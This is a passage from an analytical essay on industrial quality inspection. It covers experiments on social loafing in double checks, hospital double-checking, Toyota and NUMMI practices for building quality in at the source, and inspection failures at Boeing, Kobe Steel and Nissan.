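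When the scripted partner stopped marking targets, second inspectors found almost the same number of the nine targets as people working alone, 3.05 against 3.21 on average. Pairs found 67% of those targets, against 36% for people alone. The pair score combines the results of real first inspectors with those of second inspectors who had worked after the scripted partner, so no actual pair worked this way, but it agrees closely with the first experiment.

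Second inspectors also raised fewer false alarms, averaging 0.42 compared with 1.58 for people working alone. They agreed somewhat less strongly than first inspectors that they had worked as hard as they would have on their own, though the difference just missed statistical significance. Cymek suggests that they consciously chose to treat the job as a quick check.

Cymek chose the sample sizes to detect large differences between groups. The two experiments are good evidence that effort does not collapse in either position, but they could easily have missed a 10% drop.

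### When the second checker relies on the first

Other experiments did find loafing. Cymek and Dietrich Manzey had earlier asked people to check the quality of chemical products while doing two other tasks. Cymek reports that nobody loafed when partners could not see each other's results. When second checkers received the ratings of a highly reliable partner, they cut their own checking substantially and missed more defects than people who checked alone. They didn't use the saved time to work harder on another task for which they alone were responsible. First checkers did not loaf in either version, and the pairs still found more defects than individuals.

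The main difference from the mammogram task is the workload. Someone with three tasks has more to gain by trusting a colleague on one of them. Cymek thinks this may explain the different results, although the experiments also differed in other ways.

In another of Cymek's studies, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), two people monitored an automated process at the same time instead of one after the other. Participants who expected only the team's performance to count made fewer checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer automation failures. Together, the two partners did no better than one person. For a 25% drop to cancel the benefit of a second monitor, either people working alone must have caught about 90% of failures or more, or the partners must have tended to miss the same ones.

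In the same study, other participants expected feedback on their own performance afterward. They monitored about as well as people working alone, and their pairs did gain an advantage. This remedy was easy to apply, and its effect fits the older finding that people stop loafing once someone can identify their contribution.

People may also take less care when a machine has already checked the work. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch had 42 students search images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. Half worked alone. The others believed they were double-checking boards that a robot arm in the same room had already inspected. The robot's marks were correct for the first three quarters of the session, and then it missed five defects. Students working with the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for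 students working alone.

The students with the robot missed more than twice as many defects as the others, an average of 1.7 compared with 0.8. Yet they searched for as long, covered as much of each board, and said that they had tried hard and felt responsible. Cymek and colleagues suggest that these students looked at the boards without really taking in what they saw. If so, a manager who timed or watched them would not have noticed a problem.

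Some of the difference may come from the rarity of unmarked defects and not from lower motivation, since people miss more targets when targets are rare, whether or not they have a partner. Students working alone had 96 defects to find, spread over the whole session, while students with the robot had only five that it had not already marked, all near the end. The statistical evidence is also fairly weak, because the result seems to reach significance only on a one-sided test.

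A bad partner has the opposite effect. Bertović gave 55 people, mostly trainees in materials testing, a set of ultrasonic images and a report supposedly written by an earlier inspector. She had planted three missed defects, eight sizing errors and two false alarms in the report. She told some participants that the inspector had years of experience, expecting them to trust him and make less effort, but this made no difference. Participants in both groups noticed the poor work, rated their own performance above his, and had a higher detection rate, though they made as many sizing errors as he did. A checker's trust seems to depend more on the quality of the earlier work than on the inspector's reputation.

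### The person who works first

In nearly all of these results, the person who loafs is the one who checks second. She can see that her partner has done good work and conclude that there is little left for her to do. The complaint about inspection departments, however, concerns the person who works first. An operator works before the inspection, so she can only expect that it will happen, and she knows that someone may find her mistakes.

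Bertović tested this position directly in her other experiment, in which 29 people, 23 of them trainees, examined ultrasonic images of a copper canister for spent nuclear fuel. Each did the task twice, once alone and once believing that a partner would repeat it afterward. She kept the results anonymous, which should have encouraged loafing, but found no significant difference in how many defects people detected or how accurately they measured them.

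The results for first checkers can be set beside those of people working alone.

| Experiment | Measure | Alone | First, with a check to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cymek, findings kept private | Targets found, out of 9 | 3.58 | 4.47 |
| Cymek, findings passed on | Targets found, out of 9 | 3.51 | 4.36 |
| Bertović | Defects missed, out of 37 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Bertović | Defects measured wrongly, out of 34 | about 5 | about 6 |

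None of the differences is statistically significant. In Cymek's experiments, the people who expected a second check did better. Only Bertović's measurement errors, which were about a fifth higher, point toward the critics' claim. By the break-even formula, a good inspector would far more than make up for an increase of that size.

Bertović's experiment was not a strong test. The participants assessed the same images under both conditions in a session of about two hours, so they may simply have repeated their first answers. She also thinks they found the task useful for their training and may have assumed their classmates would check their work. People tend not to loaf when they value the work or the group.

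The study by Conte and Jacobs is the most likely exception. Participants looked for errors in transcripts, either alone or with a backup that checked before or after them. Bertović reports that people working alone made fewer errors than people with a backup, and that those with a backup did worse when they thought the backup was highly reliable. The clearest loss Cymek reports from this study was again in the second position, among people who followed a highly reliable checker. But a worker who expects an excellent check later could reason in much the same way, so the result is a reason not to assume that people in the first position are unaffected.

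### Double checks at work

The laboratory sessions described here lasted between one and two hours, and participants knew that a researcher was studying them. Effort might hold up for that long and then decline over months as workers learn that the inspector catches most mistakes and that nobody complains.

Researchers disagree about how real workplaces differ from the laboratory. Hüffmeier, Hertel and colleagues, in *In field settings group members (often) show effort gains*, argue that psychologists came to see loafing as nearly inevitable partly because they relied on laboratory experiments, and that people in real groups often work harder than they do alone. But Linda Onnasch, who worked with Cymek on the robot study, said in Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* that motivation falls much further in long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback. Both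 views could be right if the groups that work harder do varied work they care about, but a factory inspection line in the 1920s sounds more like the jobs Onnasch describes.

Hospitals are probably a better source of evidence, because many require two nurses to check high-risk drugs before giving them to a patient. In interview studies that Cymek cites, double-checking carried a risk that each person would feel less responsible, skip the check when rushed, or defer to a senior colleague.

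It is hard to tell from error rates whether people take less care when someone checks after them. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications with one nurse checking and 2.12 with two. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically. There are two possible explanations for the 29% reduction. The second nurse may catch 29% of errors while the first is as careful as ever, or the second may catch half of them while the first makes about 40% more errors than when checking alone.

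Other hospital studies have similar problems. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a hospital in Victoria that began letting registered nurses check some drugs alone instead of with a second person. Staff reported four errors in seven months, compared with five in the same months of the previous year, far too few to show whether the second check had helped. In *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, double-checking was associated with a 30% lower risk that a patient would miss a dose. The same article cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking lowers error rates, partly because most studies had not established whether the two checks were independent.

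*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, shows how misleading a simple comparison can be. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked everything. Units with no double check had only 1.65 times the odds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Checking some drugs is unlikely to be so much worse than checking none, so the units probably differed in other ways, such as how readily their staff reported mistakes.

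Often the second check hardly takes place. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with opioids, participants carried out a median of one of the seven steps of a proper double check, though they detected or avoided a median of six out of eight errors and hazards. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, found that interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse commonly hinder double checks. It also warns that a documented check may not have been independent, since one nurse may only confirm what the other has just told her. A hospital that requires two checks may therefore often get only one, even when both nurses sign. If the first nurse knows this, she has good reason to stay careful, and a study of such a hospital would find no loafing even if a reliable second check would have caused it.

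### Checkers and makers

These experiments also differ from a factory in how people are paid. Cymek paid every participant €20, and the students in the robot study received course credit. A machinist on piece rates earns more by working faster, but nobody in these experiments did. Shepperd's third condition, that people hold back when they have too much to lose by contributing, was therefore largely missing from the laboratory.

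None of the experiments sent rejected work back to the first person, either. Springfield's pieceworkers lost pay for a rejected part, so they had reason to fear the inspector as well as rely on him. Taylor's ball inspectors, whose pay depended on what the over-inspectors found, became more accurate by his account. An experiment with both piece rates and penalties for rejects might find more or less loafing than Cymek did, depending on whether the piece rate or the penalty was larger.

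The participants were also checkers, not makers, and the targets were in the images before anyone looked at them. If a first checker stopped searching altogether, the second would still have the same images to search as someone working alone, so the pair would do no worse than one person unless the second checker loafed too. But an operator who stops measuring her pins may not notice that the lathe has drifted, and it will go on producing bad pins until someone does. Her carelessness then increases the number of defects that reach the inspector, which no first checker in these experiments could do.

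## How did Japanese manufacturers give quality back to production workers?

When a separate department inspects parts, an operator whose lathe has drifted may not find out for hours, and may never find out if the inspectors send her bad pins to a repair crew instead of back to her. According to Juran's *A History of Managing for Quality in the United States-Part 2*, Japanese manufacturers found after the Second World War that their reputation for shoddy goods was a major obstacle to selling abroad. Over the following decades, they developed practices that moved checking closer to production workers and gave them ways to act on the results.

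### What each practice gives the worker

The simplest method was self-inspection. A worker looks over or measures each piece before she passes it on, using a written standard and a gauge at her own station. This returns the checking to her, but not the power to fix what she finds. Workers had both in the stamping department of New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI), a car plant in Fremont, California, that General Motors and Toyota opened as a joint venture in 1984. The department's manager, Bill Borton, said its production line had no inspectors and everybody could do repairs. His account appears in *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'* (Adler, 1992), a study based mainly on interviews with workers, managers and union officials.

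People often overlook their own mistakes or let a doubtful piece through. The industrial engineer Shigeo Shingo therefore recommended successive checks, in which each worker examines what the previous worker did before starting her own operation. If she finds a fault, she passes the piece straight back, and the worker who made the mistake repairs it and looks for the cause. As with an inspector, someone else checks the work, but the worker who made the defect hears about it within minutes and is responsible for fixing it. Successive checks also make each worker's contribution identifiable, which should discourage loafing.

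Shingo preferred to catch mistakes before they became defects, a method he called source inspection. His best-known example is a small switch with two springs, one of which the assemblers sometimes forgot. He had them put two springs in a dish before starting each switch. If a spring was still in the dish at the end, the assembler knew she had left it out and could put it in. Mistake-proofing, or *poka-yoke*, builds this kind of check into tools and machines. NUMMI described devices that detect a missing part or an improper assembly and reject the part or stop the conveyor.

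Mistake-proofing lowers the first-pass defect rate without requiring workers to take more care, since a bored assembler can see a spring left in a dish as easily as a keen assembler can. A fall in defects at a plant with many such devices is therefore not evidence that its workers feel more responsible.

Toyota's word for stopping work as soon as something goes wrong is *jidoka*. The idea goes back to Sakichi Toyoda, the founder of the Toyota group, whose automatic loom stopped itself whenever a thread broke. One worker could then look after several dozen looms, according to Shook (2009) in *How NUMMI Changed Its Culture*. On an assembly line, a worker who sees a problem pulls a cord, which lights up her station number on a board and brings her team leader. At NUMMI, the line stopped unless the two of them solved the problem and pulled the cord again within 60 seconds, according to Adler,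 Goldoftas and Levine (1997) in *Stability and Change at NUMMI*.

The cord lets workers stop production. Shook, who helped Toyota develop the training for NUMMI's employees, recalls GM managers asking whether Toyota really intended to give these workers the right to stop the line. Toyota replied that it intended to give them the obligation to stop it whenever they found a problem.

Gauges and cords don't help much with poor material or badly designed jobs, which Deming thought only management could fix. He wrote in 1972 that quality circles gave Japanese workers a chance to act on some of these causes. In a quality circle, a small group of workers from the same workshop meets regularly to study recurring problems and propose remedies. NUMMI had similar groups. Coltman reports in *Unleashing the Power of Kaizen at NUMMI* that most met for half an hour every two weeks, on overtime pay, to discuss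 quality and safety and to solve problems. One team of stamping workers analyzed two or three hundred press stoppages.

Kaoru Ishikawa, an engineer who promoted quality circles, taught that the next process is the customer. Under this rule, a worker finds out what the person at the next station needs and treats that person's complaints as she would a buyer's. A colonial craftsman knew many of his buyers, whereas a worker who fits car door hinges never meets the driver. She can meet the person who has to hang the door, so the rule gives her someone nearby to answer to and perhaps a reason to care, though it gives her no tools or authority.

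### One defect on two lines

In 1995, Shook watched a worker at an American car plant near Detroit attach the wrong part to a car. An automated process was down for the day, and the man was using a workaround. He quickly realized his mistake, but the car had already left his station. He had no cord to pull and no team leader nearby. A red button about 30 paces away would have shut down the whole line and brought a supervisor. Shook thought the man probably would not have liked the supervisor's response. The man did nothing, and nobody but Shook learned of the mistake.

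This worker had checked his own work well enough to see that it was wrong, but he had no practical way to fix it.

If a final inspector finds the wrong part three hours later, she marks the car and a repair crew replaces the part, but the worker who attached it may never hear about it. On a line like NUMMI's, the worker pulls the cord as soon as he sees the mistake. His team leader arrives within about a minute, and they can replace the part and ask why the workaround made the wrong one so easy to pick up. If he doesn't notice the mistake, the worker at the next station may see it a minute later and tell him.

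Fast detection matters most when a fault repeats. Suppose someone has filled a rack with the wrong parts, so that every car gets one until a checker notices and tells the worker. If the checker is D cars downstream and catches a fraction c of bad cars, the line will make D + 1/c bad cars on average before she finds one. The table gives illustrative figures for a line that makes one car a minute.

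| Who or what checks | Cars downstream (D) | Catch rate (c) | Bad cars made by the time of the first catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final inspector, three hours away | 180 | 0.8 | about 181 |
| Worker at the next station | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Reliable device at the station | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The worker at the next station misses half the bad cars that pass her, but the line makes only a sixtieth as many bad cars with her checking as it does with the inspector, who misses fewer but is farther down the line. The inspector is more likely to catch a single slip like the one in Detroit. If the two miss defects independently, using both lets through 10% of single slips, compared with 20% for the inspector alone, so a plant that adds checks along the line still has reason to keep its final inspectors.

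Stocks of parts also delay the discovery of defects, because a bad part may sit in a warehouse before anyone tries to fit it. GM designed its plants to hold several weeks of parts, according to Adler, while NUMMI held about two days' worth and Toyota's Takaoka plant in Japan about two hours' worth. Some of the faster feedback therefore came from holding less inventory rather than from changing who did the inspecting.

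### Pulling the cord

Toyota's managers were not sure American workers would use the cord as intended. Kan Higashi, NUMMI's second president, recalled "heavy arguments" about installing it, because some feared workers would pull it just to get a rest.

At first, workers at NUMMI did not routinely pull the cord. The Lean Enterprise Institute's *More Crisis Control at Boeing and the FAA*, also by Shook, retells a story from the plant's early days, when the line seemed to have hardly any problems. The American managers were delighted, but the Japanese managers suspected that something was wrong. Tatsuro Toyoda, NUMMI's first president, saw a worker struggling with an assembly and encouraged him to pull the cord. When the worker did, Toyoda thanked him. Word spread, and workers were soon pulling cords routinely.

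By the time of Adler's interviews, there were about 100 pulls a day on the final assembly line and about 30 minutes of stoppage per shift, according to Gary Convis, the vice president for manufacturing. That is roughly 6% of an eight-hour shift, a considerable loss of output. Convis measured progress in quality by the gradual fall in pulls and stoppages.

Bob Silva, a team leader from the union's opposition caucus, gave Adler a less flattering reason why workers might pull the cord less often. He said supervisors had begun to restart the line immediately, sometimes without finding out what was wrong, because their superiors were tracking who caused the downtime. Adler's later interviews suggested that this problem was temporary. Even so, a drop in cord pulls, like a drop in an inspector's count of rejects, can mean either that workers are making fewer defects or that they are reporting fewer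 of them.

Workers are more likely to report their own mistakes if managers don't punish them for it. Lean Blog's *Inside the 1987 NUMMI Management Practices Executive Summary* (2026) quotes a company document that emphasized finding the cause of a problem rather than someone to blame. American trainees at Takaoka told Shook that their hosts asked "five whys" while people at home asked "five whos". Workers were still responsible for their work, and Takaoka's trainers called out anyone who kept repeating the same mistake. The pieceworkers at Springfield lost pay for rejected parts, so they had a reason to hide bad parts. NUMMI's contract allowed no individual performance pay, so a worker there lost no pay by pointing out her own bad part.

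### American and Japanese air conditioners

In 1981 and 1982, David Garvin of Harvard Business School visited nearly all the American plants that made room air conditioners, as well as plants in Japan. The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan enters as quality competitor in hot US air-conditioner market* reported in August 1983 that he found a median of 63.5 assembly-line defects per 100 units among American manufacturers, compared with fewer than one among Japanese manufacturers. The average American rate of service calls in the first year of warranty was almost 17 times the Japanese rate.

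The manufacturers objected that companies defined defects differently. An executive at Emerson Quiet Kool said his company counted paint dots and crooked labels. If American plants counted more trivial faults than Japanese plants did, the assembly-line figures would exaggerate the gap. Service calls are probably the safer comparison, because few customers call a repairman about a crooked label. The gap in service calls may also be smaller because American inspectors caught a larger share of the defects that reached inspection. A 17-fold difference is still very large, although service calls also depend on how well a company designs its product and what parts it buys.

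Workers' carelessness would have to be extreme to explain a gap this large. Most of the experiments on people who expected someone to check their work later found no clear loss of care, though carelessness over years in a factory might do much more damage.

Garvin found similar assembly-line layouts in Japan and the United States and thought the Japanese advantage lay in "doing the little things right." Most of the newspaper's examples are things that managers control. Japanese companies reviewed their defect data daily, while the best American company did so ten times a month. Reports of problems in the field reached Japanese factories in a week to a month and American factories in a month to a year. At most Japanese plants, line supervisors believed quality was the top priority, while most American supervisors said it was meeting the production schedule. These differences suggest that American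 managers were slower to learn about defects and less inclined to act on them, but they don't isolate the effect of moving inspection.

Juran also gives much of the credit to managers, whom he calls the unsung heroes of the Japanese quality revolution. In Japan, upper managers led the effort themselves, and companies trained managers at every level as well as engineers and workers. Many American companies in the 1980s instead exhorted their workers to "do it right the first time." This made workers responsible for quality without giving them the means to measure their work or stop the line. Companies eventually abandoned the approach, which had caused a good deal of division. In Juran's view, it failed because most quality problems had come from managerial and technological processes, not from careless workers.

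### Fremont before and after 1984

NUMMI is a better test in one respect, because many of the same people worked in the same building under two systems. GM ran the Fremont plant until 1982, and its quality and productivity were among the worst in the company. The Lean Enterprise Institute reproduces a photograph from about 1964 that shows the plant's separate inspection and repair area. NUMMI produced its first car in December 1984. It hired 2,200 hourly workers over 20 months, about 85% of them from the old plant.

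Adler reproduces figures from John Krafcik, a researcher who had worked as a quality engineer at NUMMI. The hours in the table cover hourly workers outside stamping, molding and seat assembly, and Krafcik adjusted them for differences in cars, automation and workers' relief time.

| | GM-Fremont | NUMMI | Takaoka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of hourly labor per car | 24.2 | 16.3 | 15.5 |
| Consumer Reports reliability index (higher is better) | 2.6–3.0 | 3.6–3.8 | 3.8–4.0 |

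The reliability index reflects what owners experienced, so it measures the car's design and the defects that left the factory, not the first-pass defect rate. By itself, it can't show whether workers made fewer mistakes or inspectors caught more of them. Labor hours provide a little evidence that workers made fewer mistakes. If NUMMI had improved its cars by inspecting and repairing more of them at the end of the line, hours per car should have gone up, but they fell by a third.

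Much of that fall probably came from harder work. GM had designed jobs at Fremont to keep an experienced worker busy for about 45 seconds in every 60, while NUMMI aimed for about 57. That change alone would reduce 24.2 hours to about 19. Workers at the old plant therefore had more spare time to check their parts, but they lacked a routine that made checking part of the job and a good way to report what they found.

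By Borton's account, his stamping department did even better, scrapping 0.2% of its parts when 3% or 4% was typical at GM. But a department where everybody can repair parts will scrap fewer of them even if it makes as many bad ones. The stamping plant was also new, whereas Toyota had changed little else in the factory.

Some workers did say they cared more. Rick Madrid, a team leader in quality control, told Adler that he had hated everything about the plant under GM and wouldn't have minded if someone had driven a forklift through a wall. At NUMMI, he said, "My job here is to care." He blamed his earlier attitude on his managers and on eight years of mind-numbing work mounting truck tires, and didn't mention inspectors. His story supports the view that the way a company organizes work can change how much care people take, but it doesn't show that separate inspection had made him careless.

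### What else changed at Fremont

In 2009, Shook wrote that the only thing that had changed was the production and management system. Fifteen years later, in the Lean Enterprise Institute article, he pointed out that the car had changed too. GM had built four brands at Fremont, with 112 body styles and billions of possible option combinations. In its first year, NUMMI built one model, with one body style, one engine and transmission, and seven option packages. Shook argued that this simpler car, with the right parts always available, would have greatly improved quality at the old plant even without Toyota's production system. He had spent years teaching that system, so he had little reason to understate its contribution.

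Adler thought the design of the car could not be the whole explanation, because NUMMI's performance was close to Takaoka's. The comparison does not really support this, because NUMMI's Nova was a version of the Corolla that Takaoka made. It is much better evidence that the system did not depend on Japanese workers.

Owners of NUMMI cars reported 117 problems per 100 cars in the 1989 J.D. Power survey, 145 in 1990 and 117 again in 1991, although workers kept their cords throughout. Adler links the 1990 rise to the introduction of a new model, the Prizm, for which several new American suppliers provided parts that needed refinement. MacDuffie and Pil (1995), in a chapter of the book *Lean Work*, reduce the influence of such outside factors in their comparison of assembly plants by counting only defects under the plant's direct control, such as water leaks and poor paint, and excluding those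 that come from the engine or transmission.

Adler and colleagues report that NUMMI also gave production workers more than 250 hours of training in their first six months, while a typical American auto worker usually got no more than 40 in the first year. The first 450 team and group leaders spent three weeks training at Toyota's Takaoka plant. Without this preparation, workers might not have known when to pull the andon cord.

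NUMMI also promised not to lay workers off unless severe economic conditions threatened its survival, and it kept the promise in 1988 when it was running at less than 60% of capacity. Managers told Adler that the promise made workers willing to suggest improvements, since a better method would not put a colleague out of work. Some workers said instead that people worked hard because they were afraid of losing their jobs again. About 40% of the displaced Fremont workers were still unemployed at the end of 1983. George Nano, who chaired the union's bargaining committee, replied that plenty of other plants had closed and laid people off without a similar improvement in quality, because their managers had not changed.

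Worker selection probably explains less. Applicants went through three days of tests, but NUMMI hired most of the former Fremont workers who applied, including the entire union hierarchy and well-known militants.

Higher pay probably explains little of NUMMI's better quality, because wages there followed the national union contract and were only slightly higher than at other GM plants. Most of the other changes came at the same time, so we can't tell how much the cars would have improved if GM had kept its old models, suppliers and managers and only moved the inspectors' work to the line. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for the whole system than for any one part of it.

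### The inspection that remained

Separate inspection continued alongside these practices. NUMMI's body shop checked every body for defects in the metal and the welds, and inspection remained the last stage of production, after assembly. Nine people made periodic inspections in Borton's stamping department, even though he wanted inspection to be everybody's job. GM audited the plant's quality every quarter, and Borton went over the results with his workers at monthly meetings. Japanese law required a final inspection of each new car for the domestic market, and Nissan admitted in 2017 that uncertified staff had done some of these inspections. Shook was enthusiastic about building in quality at the source, but he thought some inspection after the work was finished would always be necessary.

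The number of inspectors is therefore a poor guide to how much checking a plant does. A plant where assemblers check their own and their neighbors' parts could have far fewer inspectors than Hawthorne did and still check each part more often.

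## What has gone wrong where separate inspectors were removed or lacked independence?

Production workers who check their own output find mistakes sooner than a distant inspector does, but they also have deadlines to meet. If they alone decide what is good enough to ship, a late order gives them a reason to pass a doubtful product. Boeing, Kobe Steel and Nissan have all had serious trouble with inspection or with the work it is supposed to check. US drug regulations directly address the conflict between output and quality, so they are a useful standard for judging the three companies.

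### The power to reject a batch

Section 211.22 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations requires drug manufacturers to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, containers, labels, part-finished materials and finished drugs. The unit also approves production procedures and reviews production records for errors. Other sections require each batch record to identify who carried out and who checked each significant step, and prohibit the company from releasing a batch until the unit has approved its records.

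The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces these rules, does not expect the unit to ensure good drugs just by rejecting bad ones. In 2006 guidance, it told manufacturers to build quality into the product because testing alone cannot ensure it. Many laboratory tests destroy tablets, so a company can test only a few from each batch. If 1% of the tablets are bad, a random sample of 20 will contain no bad ones about 82% of the time.

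The FDA asks production staff to make the drug properly, which depends on their ownership of quality. It also asks that someone independent, who isn't responsible for output, then decide whether the company can sell the drug.

The lathe example shows why inspector independence and producer ownership both matter. The share of pins that escape is p1(1 − ch), where p1 is the first-pass defect rate, c is the share of defects the inspector catches, and h is the share of those that the company holds back. Ownership mainly lowers p1, and independence mainly protects h. In the example, the inspector caught 80% of the bad pins, and the shop held back every one he caught. If managers behind on their orders overruled him half the time, escapes would rise from 0.4% to 1.2% at a first-pass defect rate of 2%, even though he was as good at finding defects as before.

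A company can have independent inspection without producers taking ownership of quality, or the reverse. Juran described central inspection departments that had some independence, but production managers left quality to them. In a small workshop where a careful craftsman ships his own work, he takes ownership of its quality, but nobody independent inspects it.

### Boeing's inspection cuts

In late 2018, Boeing told its machinists' union that it would eliminate thousands of quality checks. Bend Bulletin's *Boeing overhauls quality controls* reported that the plan would cut the number of inspectors in the Puget Sound region, around Seattle, from just over 3,000 to little more than 2,000 by the end of 2020.

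Boeing's argument resembled Shingo's case for mistake-proofing. The company was redesigning parts so that mechanics could fit them more easily, changing the order of assembly, and introducing better tools and more automation. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Boeing's overhaul of quality controls hits inspector jobs* describes a tool that halved the work in one intricate job at the joint between a 787's wing and fuselage. Boeing considered the tool so accurate that the result needed no inspection.

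The break-even for adding an inspector also applies to removing one. Unless someone later in the process finds the defects the inspector used to catch, the new tools and methods must eliminate at least as large a share of defects as he did. An accurate tool could well do that on one job, but Boeing was removing thousands of checks, and success on one job is weak evidence of success on the others.

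The union objected that the plan would put a heavier burden on mechanics and, as GeekWire reported, remove the "second set of eyes" from thousands of work packages. The Herald's *Boeing revamps quality control* reported that the union's newspaper also accused Boeing of pressing inspectors to have defects fixed without recording them. One inspector told The Herald that the figures showed better quality "only because the defects aren't being identified."

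Both sides had other interests, since the union was defending up to 900 jobs and Boeing stood to save money. But the inspector was right that the number of recorded defects can fall just because fewer people are looking. Boeing could have avoided this problem by having inspectors recheck a random sample of the jobs they no longer inspected routinely, much as Taylor's over-inspectors rechecked lots of bicycle balls.

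IAM, the machinists' union, appealed to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates Boeing. The union also demanded to bargain over the lost jobs, which seems to have been more effective, according to *Boeing Still Can't Build Planes, Part 4⁹*, a blog post that quotes another article. Boeing agreed that experts chosen by the union could review data from areas that were losing inspections and use the company's own risk criteria to propose bringing some back. The union later announced that Boeing had reinstated critical inspections.

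In February 2024, the union and Boeing still disagreed about how many inspections Boeing had restored. The union wanted thousands reinstated, while Boeing said it had already restored them and had 20% more inspectors in its commercial division than in 2019 (Fortune, 2024). The reversal suggests that Boeing cut too many inspections, at least in some areas, or decided the dispute was not worth continuing, but it does not show whether more defects reached airlines.

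### The missing bolts

On January 5, 2024, a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 during Alaska Airlines Flight 1282. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening where some airlines have an extra emergency exit. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, did not name the inspection cuts in its finding of probable cause.

Spirit AeroSystems had built the fuselage in Kansas and sent it to Boeing's plant in Renton, Washington. AirlineGeeks' *NTSB Releases Final Report on Alaska Door Plug Blowout* reports that an inspection on arrival found badly installed rivets, and that workers had to remove the door plug to repair them. Someone later put the plug back without the four bolts that should have secured it. Any one of the bolts would have prevented the accident, according to Michigan Public (2025), and investigators never found out who did the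 work.

Boeing's procedure required workers who removed a part to record the removal, so that others could make sure the bolts went back. In *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), the NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. The NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* specifies that workers needed these to follow the parts removal procedure consistently and correctly. The board also found that the FAA had been ineffective in making Boeing fix "repetitive and systemic" problems with the procedure.

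The inspector who found the rivets did his job, and the danger arose during the repair. The break-even calculations for the lathe assumed that every reworked pin was good. But repairing an aircraft can mean taking apart something that was already correctly assembled, which creates a new chance to make a mistake.

This was mainly a failure of ownership. Boeing had no record of who refitted the door plug, so nobody could hold that person responsible. Workers may have cared a great deal about their work but not known how to document the removal. The NTSB emphasized training and guidance, which fits that explanation better than it fits indifference.

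More inspectors would have helped only if one of them had known there was a job to inspect, because an inspector who works from a list of completed jobs will not check one that is missing from it, however independent he is. He might still have noticed the missing bolts if he had inspected every door plug regardless of the paperwork. The drug rules reduce this risk by requiring a name for each significant step, but that safeguard can also fail if someone forgets to record a step.

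### Kobe Steel's test data

Kobe Steel, a Japanese metals manufacturer, revealed in 2017 that its staff had falsified or fabricated inspection data for products that fell short of specifications. According to Kobe Steel's *Key Facts Revealed by the Independent Investigation Committee's Investigation* (2018), the company discovered the misconduct when it reviewed shipments from September 2016 to August 2017. It then set up an independent investigation committee chaired by a former senior prosecutor. The head office had also carried out an emergency audit (Kobe Steel, 2018).

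Falsifying a result and fabricating one are different failures of inspection. If a technician measures a weak sheet of metal and changes the number, he has caught the defect, but nobody holds the sheet back, so the hold rate, h, is zero. If he makes up a number without testing the sheet, the catch rate is zero. The customer receives the same certificate of acceptable strength in both cases.

In November 2017, Kobe Steel said its scandal arose because it had concentrated on working efficiently and its quality controls and "back checks" were inadequate (Fox Business, *Kobe Steel says focus on profit, targets led to scandal*). It also said workers were under pressure to meet deadlines and excessively strict requirements.

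These findings support independence, but that takes more than moving the inspectors to another department. Inspectors in a separate department would have felt the same pressure if their managers also answered for late deliveries. Someone with no stake in the shipment could have provided a useful check by comparing the certificate with the original measurement.

Because the requirements were strict, some of Kobe Steel's metal may have been good enough for its purpose even though it failed them, like the out-of-tolerance rifle parts at Springfield. But customers could not judge that, because the company had given them false numbers. If a specification was tighter than necessary, Kobe Steel could have asked the customer to relax it or to accept a particular lot.

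We can also learn little from the falsified data about how carefully production workers made the metal. Deming would have pointed out that a skilled and careful crew may miss a specification that its equipment cannot reliably meet. The Kobe Steel case is therefore weak evidence about producer ownership of quality, though it is strong evidence about the decision to release a product.

### Nissan's borrowed stamps

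Japan's transport ministry lets manufacturers carry out the legally required final inspection of mass-produced models on its behalf, if they use qualified inspectors they have named in advance.

In September 2017, ministry officials found trainees inspecting cars alone at the Shonan plant of Nissan's affiliate Nissan Shatai. The trainees marked the inspection sheets with stamps bearing certified inspectors' names. Nissan hired a law firm to investigate. Hirao, Yamada and colleagues (2017), in *調査報告書* ("Investigation Report"), drew on interviews with 490 people involved in inspection and found that trainees routinely did certified inspectors' work at five of the six plants. The practice dated from about 1989 at the Oppama plant and possibly from 1979 at Tochigi.

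According to Nissan's *Report summary of final vehicle inspection issue at plants in Japan* (2017), staff concealed that trainees were inspecting vehicles. Foremen moved the trainees off the inspection line during audits or gave them certified inspectors' badges to wear. Some trainees received the answers along with their qualifying exams.

Nissan's inspectors belonged to quality assurance departments, not to the teams that assembled the cars, but production strongly influenced their work. At Nissan Shatai, one executive was in charge of both production and quality assurance, and a production management group calculated how many people the inspection line needed. The company expected that number to fall each year, and the calculation did not distinguish certified inspectors from trainees. At Shonan, a new worker counted as a full member of the line after one week, although training for most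 of the inspection line officially took two months.

Planners at Oppama calculated that a second shift would leave the plant more than 20 inspectors short. Managers brought in temporary workers to fill the gap, and experienced inspectors had to train them while keeping up with the line. A supervisor who kept all the trainees off the line until they were certified would have struggled to get all the cars inspected.

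The shortage cannot be the whole explanation, because the practice was decades old and most inspectors at Tochigi had hardly noticed one. The investigators gave more weight to a widespread belief that anyone who had learned a check could do it, certified or not.

Foremen tested whether trainees were ready by timing their work and sending cars with deliberate faults down the line to see whether they caught the faults. Taylor's foreman used a similar method with his prepared lots of balls. Inspectors had an obvious reason to tell the lawyers that trainees were competent, but training records at some plants slightly support their claim.

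The official two-month training period also seemed unreasonable. It looked wasteful for learning one station, which took between a week and a month, but learning every station on the line took much longer than two months. One person at Tochigi estimated a year or more. This made it easy for inspectors to think the rule was at fault.

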